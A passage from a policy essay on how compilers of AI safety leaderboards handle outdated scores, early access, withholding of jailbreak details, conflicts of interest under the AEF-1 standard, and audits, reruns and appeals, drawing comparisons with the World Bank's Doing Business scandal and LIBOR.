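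FAR.AI promised in its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), to update the leaderboard as new models came out. It doesn't appear to have announced new scores for these four developers between August and early November, although it kept testing other products and may have updated the leaderboard without an announcement. Gray Swan's December tracker covers the newer models, but it uses different tests and can't supply the missing dollar figures.

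A model's safety score is a poor guide to how safe its successor will be. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on its own tests. A newer model can also be less secure. On the F5 Labs security board in August, one xAI model had the lowest score, 45.20, while the Grok 4.3 release before it had scored 70.28.

The scores in FAR.AI's table are still useful to anyone who uses the older models, and many firms don't switch on release day. But readers need to know which scores are out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A compiler could similarly mark a score as "superseded" when a new version appears, and as "unconfirmed" when a developer changes the safeguards of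 a model already on sale.

### Who sees the scores first

Public scores help the most people when anyone can reuse them. Gray Swan (2026) publishes its tracker's results under a Creative Commons license, so journalists and other compilers may copy them if they give credit.

A compiler that needs income could keep the scores free and charge for extra analysis. Charging for early access to the scores would be riskier. Until 2013, for example, the news company Thomson Reuters sold the results of the University of Michigan's consumer confidence survey to subscribers five minutes before the public got them, and to some high-speed traders two seconds before that. It stopped selling the two-second lead after New York's attorney general began investigating. Safety scores move markets much less, but a subscriber who learned of a failing score a week early could stop using a model while everyone else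 kept buying it.

Developers have a better claim to see results early, because they can spot errors. They can also use the time to fix a weakness in the model, which helps their customers, or to prepare a publicity campaign against the score. A compiler can limit such campaigns by giving every developer the same number of days and setting the publication date in advance. If a developer fixes the model before publication, the compiler could publish the original and retest scores side by side.

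### What to keep back

To judge most safety scores, readers need the model's version, the date, the number of attempts, the level of access to the model and the margin of error, but not working attacks or a model's instructions for making a weapon. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing such dangerous material from reports where it isn't essential to the result, or showing it only to evaluators with strong security. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

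Withholding an attack method protects people only if criminals can't easily find it elsewhere. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the building blocks of some of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks were on public forums and code sites, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. A compiler has more reason to withhold a new attack, or a new combination of old ones.

A score alone can help an attacker, because a ranking by ease of attack shows which model to try first. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a developer replaces a model after 12 weeks (84 days), a score delayed by 90 days would come out after the model had been replaced. For most models, it makes more sense to publish the score promptly and withhold the details of the attack until the developer has had time to respond. A delay of a few days for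 an urgent repair could be worthwhile if a model is so easy to break that its score alone would attract attackers. Delay helps less with open-weight models, because a repair doesn't reach copies already downloaded.

Developers shouldn't be able to remove bad results by calling them dangerous or confidential. In cases that may end in a fine, the Commission's regulation allows it to make a company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version of the document without the secret parts and briefly describe what was removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A similar rule for public scores would let readers see whether a developer had removed the wording of three attacks or the number of times they worked.

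## Who checks the compilers

Compilers, like developers, can make a score unreliable. A compiler can make a mistake, as HELM did when it gave the Pythia model a zero because of blank replies. It can also favour a developer it hopes to work with, give in to its funders, or let staff score a company they used to work for or hope to join.

A compiler can introduce this bias without publishing a false figure. Suppose it has ten close decisions to make about its method, and each will move one developer's score up or down by half a point. If it ignores who benefits, the changes will mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net change of about 1.6 points. If it decides all ten in the developer's favour, the score rises by five points, and the compiler could still defend each decision on its own.

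### How the World Bank changed its own rankings

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank published Doing Business, a yearly comparison of how easy each country's rules made it to run a company. By the end it ranked 190 economies, and some governments changed their laws to move up the ranking. Those governments were also shareholders in the Bank, and some paid it for advice on their business rules.

In 2020 employees reported irregularities in the data, and the Bank suspended the series. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021. A late draft of the 2017 report had put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was asking its members for more capital and expected China to play a key part. WilmerHale found that aides to the Bank's president had pressed the team to improve China's result, and that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her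 advisers had separately done the same. The team changed some of China's data on starting a company, borrowing and paying taxes. This raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, enough to return it to 78th place.

In the 2019 report, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country replaced Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Azerbaijan came 34th, although the correct data would have put it 28th.

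Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected WilmerHale's findings about her. The Fund's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job. The dispute was about who was responsible, since the Bank's own review had already found that China should have ranked 85th.

The Bank ended the series on the day it released the WilmerHale report. A panel of outside academics had just recommended that the Bank stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores. The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and gives each economy separate scores for its rules, its public services and how well these work in practice, but no overall rank. It surveys companies as well as experts, and it publishes the underlying answers with tools for recalculating the scores. Recalculation would expose an altered score,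 but not an answer altered before publication.

Outsiders can recheck an AI score more easily than a country ranking, but China's false ranking went unreported for more than two and a half years, and most AI models are obsolete long before that. The Bank's own employees reported the problem, so a compiler's employees also need someone outside management they can report pressure to.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

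Evaluators have no uniform set of rules to follow, as NPR reported in September 2026. The best-developed attempt at one is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. It covers independence, access and transparency. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR's staff helped to write it, so some of the organisations that use the standard also shaped it.

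AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being tested has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also clearly disclose any relevant potential conflicts of interest. More specific provisions cover shares in AI companies and evaluator staff who also work for the tested company or a direct competitor. The evaluator fills in a checklist on these points and publishes it with the results.

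METR used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. In its September letter, the Forum also names Transluce, for an evaluation of how models respond to mental health problems, and SecureBio, whose own principles expand on the standard. SecureBio says it follows those principles in every model assessment.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish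 acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

SecureBio's position is more awkward. It says it controls the wording of its public reports, but Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic and puts SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators need approval to publish. METR, in the highest tier, doesn't need approval. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report for Anthropic, so its principles on model assessments may not strictly apply. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

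### Which conditions fit a public scoreboard

A compiler that tests public models without any agreement with their developers has no redactions to negotiate. It also avoids a problem that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes, which is that companies control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or pay one. Most of AEF-1 still applies to such a compiler.

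| Subject | What it would mean for such a compiler |
|---|---|
| Control | No developer on the scoreboard controls the compiler |
| Conflicts of interest | The compiler discloses its staff's and owners' ties to every developer it scores |
| Access | It states which public version it tested, through which service and with which filters |
| Transparency | It publishes its methods and results, and withholds only dangerous material and secret test items |

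The condition on control is stricter for a compiler than for an evaluator with one client, because a scoreboard may cover ten developers. Scale AI would be a hard case because Meta's 49% stake reportedly carries no voting rights, so Scale could argue that Meta has no control. Readers of Scale's leaderboards need to know about the stake whether or not Meta has control.

Working without an agreement is also risky. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may lose their accounts or face legal threats, and cites calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them. An ordinary customer who sent as many dangerous requests as FAR.AI does could expect a ban. A developer could promise in its terms of use not to punish compilers that follow published rules.

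### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In November 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, questioned whether the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, had earlier advised OpenAI and worked for a philanthropic funder of AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust the same arrangement if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

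Under its conflict policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's conflicts would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is a good test of independence because it doesn't require proof that anyone changed a result. But the answer depends on what the outsider compares the evaluator with. Few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them learned at AI companies, so excluding everyone who has worked at one would leave few experienced testers.

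People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post, about gaps in that standard. Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have published a reply.

According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the checklist asks only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while they work on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last week, or who has an offer to join it, could truthfully answer no. Academic journals usually ask about earlier years too. *PNAS*, a leading science journal, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

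In one of his three examples, METR's November assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR had made public what the checklist question missed. Disclosure may not be enough in such a case. Professional rules for American accountants require an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to tell their firm and leave that client's audit until the matter is settled.

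The second example is a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR by September 2025. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI about eight months later, credits the researcher. The checklist doesn't mention the earlier job at OpenAI, though even a one-year look-back would probably have covered it.

The third is a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model. A one-year look-back period might have missed his work for OpenAI, but the 48-month period that *PNAS* uses would have covered it.

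None of these examples shows that anyone softened a finding. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. This was a criticism, but news of faster progress could also have pleased investors before Anthropic's share sale. Outsiders can't easily tell which way a conflict of interest would push an evaluator, so they need to know about it even when the result looks harsh.

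AEF-1 bars control by the company under test but not by its rivals. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example shows a competitor's stake but not the abuse he warns about.

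The gap matters less for a scoreboard that includes all the main developers. If Anthropic controlled a compiler that scored both Claude and GPT, it would control the compiler of its own scores, which AEF-1 forbids. The gap would remain if Anthropic's models weren't on the scoreboard.

The standard covers shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and funds his testing with money from their father, who invests in the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

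Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 also can't stop a developer from using its next invitation as leverage. A better checklist wouldn't help much, because the developer controls the invitations.

Bak-Coleman's last criticism is that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who are Coefficient Giving's main funders, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to a Forbes report cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

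Protos covered a viral post that accused METR of a conflict of interest through these donors, but did not check its claims. Moskovitz replied that the shares bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving.

The connection is better documented for Epoch AI, which received almost all of its listed gifts from Coefficient Giving. A donor whose foundation holds billions of dollars in Anthropic shares has some reason to care how Claude scores, even if all the money will go to charity. There is no sign that this has affected Epoch AI's scores, but a compiler should ask its largest donors about such holdings and publish the answers.

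Most of the gaps Bak-Coleman found are in AEF-1's specific questions. Its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover a recent job or a sister's shares, but an evaluator in a hurry will answer only the questions on the checklist.

| Gap | In the text or its use? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Past jobs, consulting and job talks | Mostly the text; METR disclosed the job talks anyway | Ask about the past four years and any current talks |
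| Control by a competitor | The text | Bar control by any AI developer |
| Shares held by siblings or parents | The text | Ask about close relatives, including those who work for a developer |
| Future access | Outside the evaluator's control | Developers commit to access in advance |
| Donors' shares | The text | Ask donors above a certain size |

Asking compilers more questions won't remove a conflict of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators, which makes it harder for them to grow too close to a developer over repeated assessments. A compiler could also rotate the staff who handle each developer's models, but it would lose some of their experience with each model, and an organisation of five people would struggle to rotate staff at all.

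### What financial regulators did after LIBOR

AEF-1 relies on evaluators to apply it to themselves. Finance had a similar arrangement for LIBOR, an interest rate that determined payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars in loans and other contracts. Each day a panel of large banks estimated the rate they would pay to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, oversaw a calculation that discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

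Some banks skewed their estimates to help their own traders or to look healthier during the financial crisis. Starting in 2012, regulators fined Barclays and other banks billions of dollars.

Discarding extreme estimates did not stop a single bank from moving the rate. Suppose eight banks submit estimates from 3.00% to 3.07%, each 0.01 points apart. The rule drops two at each end and averages the middle four, which gives 3.035%. If the bank whose honest estimate is 3.02% submits 3.20% instead, the rule discards that estimate, but a higher one takes its place in the middle four and the average rises to 3.045%. On a contract worth $10 billion, that difference is worth $1 million a year. A single grader can shift a benchmark score in the same way when the compiler drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest.

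In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Several would suit compilers of AI safety benchmark scores.

| What IOSCO asks of a benchmark's administrator | Equivalent for an AI compiler |
|---|---|
| Take responsibility for the whole benchmark, including work done by others | Answer for errors in borrowed tests and AI judges |
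| Keep staff with conflicting interests apart, and don't tie pay to the benchmark's level | Keep sales staff away from scoring |
| Have a separate oversight function review and challenge decisions | Give a committee the right to question methods and scores |
| Publish the method, and explain and consult on major changes | Announce a new aggregation rule before seeing whom it helps |
| Handle complaints through people who weren't involved in the decision | Let someone other than the original scorer judge an appeal |
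| Keep records for five years and appoint an independent auditor | Save every reply and grade, and let an outsider inspect them |

The principles aren't law, but IOSCO asked administrators to publish each year how far they complied. In 2016 the European Union wrote many of the same requirements into a regulation, with fines for breaking them. No regulator has set similar binding rules for compilers of AI safety benchmark scores.

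The comparison with LIBOR is closest for compilers that depend on what developers tell them. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about their own practices, much as LIBOR relied on what banks reported about their own borrowing. FAR.AI and Gray Swan run their own tests, so a developer can't simply send them a false number.

Regulators phased out LIBOR despite better rules, because banks were lending one another too little for anyone to check their estimates against real transactions. Its American replacement, SOFR, is calculated from actual overnight loans. A compiler can't remove judgement from safety testing so completely, but outsiders can check more of its work wherever it replaces a private opinion with a recorded reply.

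### European scores for the evaluators themselves

The European Commission plans to score outside evaluators of AI models on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026 its AI Office held a workshop on requirements for evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. It chose 20 organisations from those that applied, and 19 took part. The page for the Commission's resulting report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026), describes the planned scoring system.

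In the European Commission's view, an independent evaluator is free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This requirement covers more than AEF-1's condition on control, since a company can influence an evaluator without controlling it. For example, a large contract might count as financial influence even if the client had no power over the evaluator's decisions. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and the Commission says its views may still change.

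The evaluators' scores could matter to developers because the AI Office also judges whether developers comply with the AI Act. A developer that relied on a poorly rated evaluator might find it harder to show that it had assessed its model properly. The plan wouldn't cover a compiler that only publishes a scoreboard, but such a compiler could assess itself against the finished criteria and publish the result.

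California's governor signed the new laws on evaluators and also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Such standards might again leave out public scoreboards.

### Logs and repeat tests

Knowing whether a compiler is independent isn't enough to tell whether its scores are correct. Outsiders can check the scores directly if the compiler releases the test settings and a log of every prompt, reply and grade. According to a summary published by AISI, the Canadian AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. If a test is secret, an independent body could inspect the full logs in confidence.

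Logs can reveal a faulty grade, but not whether the model gave the recorded reply, so someone also needs to repeat part of the test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to do this. Whoever submits a result, including a developer that tested its own system, would supply the scores, settings and margins of error. An independent evaluator would review each submission, and another would rerun 2% of them. The sample would include every organisation at least once per cycle, with extra attention to results close to a serious safety threshold.

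A 2% sample is too small to rerun at least one submission from every organisation unless they submit at least 50 each on average. If 20 organisations each submitted ten results, the sample would contain only four. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that sampling leaves some of the conflict in place, and they haven't yet tested the framework in practice.

Checkers would flag a rerun whose result falls outside the reported confidence interval. That could let a sizeable error through. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 4% of 1,000 prompts, but the compiler reports 3%. The 95% interval around 3% runs from about 1.9% to 4.1%, so an accurate rerun at 4% would pass. The interval is too wide for this check because it mainly allows for the choice of prompts, and the rerun uses the same prompts.

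Checking a small part of every model's results would catch more than rerunning a few models in full. A compiler that tests 30 models a year and reruns 2% of them would rerun one only about every 20 months. If it instead gave an outsider 2% of the logged replies for every model, each check on a 12,000-prompt test would cover 240 replies. If someone had falsified 1% of the grades, the sample would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. The outsider could also resend those 240 prompts to the public model to see whether the recorded replies were plausible.

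### Corrections, appeals and sales

When a check finds an error, the compiler should keep the old score visible and explain the change. Arena didn't do this when it dropped Claude Fable 5's earlier votes. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a change corrects an error or favours a developer.

FAR.AI gave developers a chance to correct errors before publication, but they also need a way to challenge a score. In the framework by Raza and colleagues, a governing body settles disputes using the recorded evidence and logs the outcome. The compiler could publish a disputed score on time with a note that an appeal is pending, so developers can't use appeals to delay bad news until the model is obsolete.

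Appeals can bias scores upward, because developers complain only about scores that are too low. Suppose a compiler scores 10% of models three points too high and another 10% three points too low. If appeals correct all the low scores and none of the high ones, all the remaining errors favor developers. Rivals, customers and outside researchers should therefore be able to appeal too.

A compiler that sells services to developers needs to keep its sales staff away from its scores. Koivula and Tlaie use the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress then barred American auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

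The AI Evaluator Forum's letter similarly says that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. If the same rule covered public scoreboards, Arena, Gray Swan and Scale AI would probably fail it, and so might Artificial Analysis, whose chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. A milder rule would let compilers keep developers as customers if they published each developer's name and roughly what it paid, and barred sales staff from seeing scores before publication.

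Some compilers already use parts of these checks.

| Check | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Publishing full logs | Epoch AI, for most of the tests it runs |
| Regular reruns by an outsider | No major compiler appears to |
| A public record of corrections | Arena |
| Showing developers results before publication | FAR.AI |
| Appeals decided by someone other than the scorer | No major compiler appears to; Every Eval Ever, which collects other people's results, lets anyone dispute an entry |
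| A stated barrier between payment and scores | Artificial Analysis bars payment for results; Gray Swan says it funds its public tests and controls their findings |
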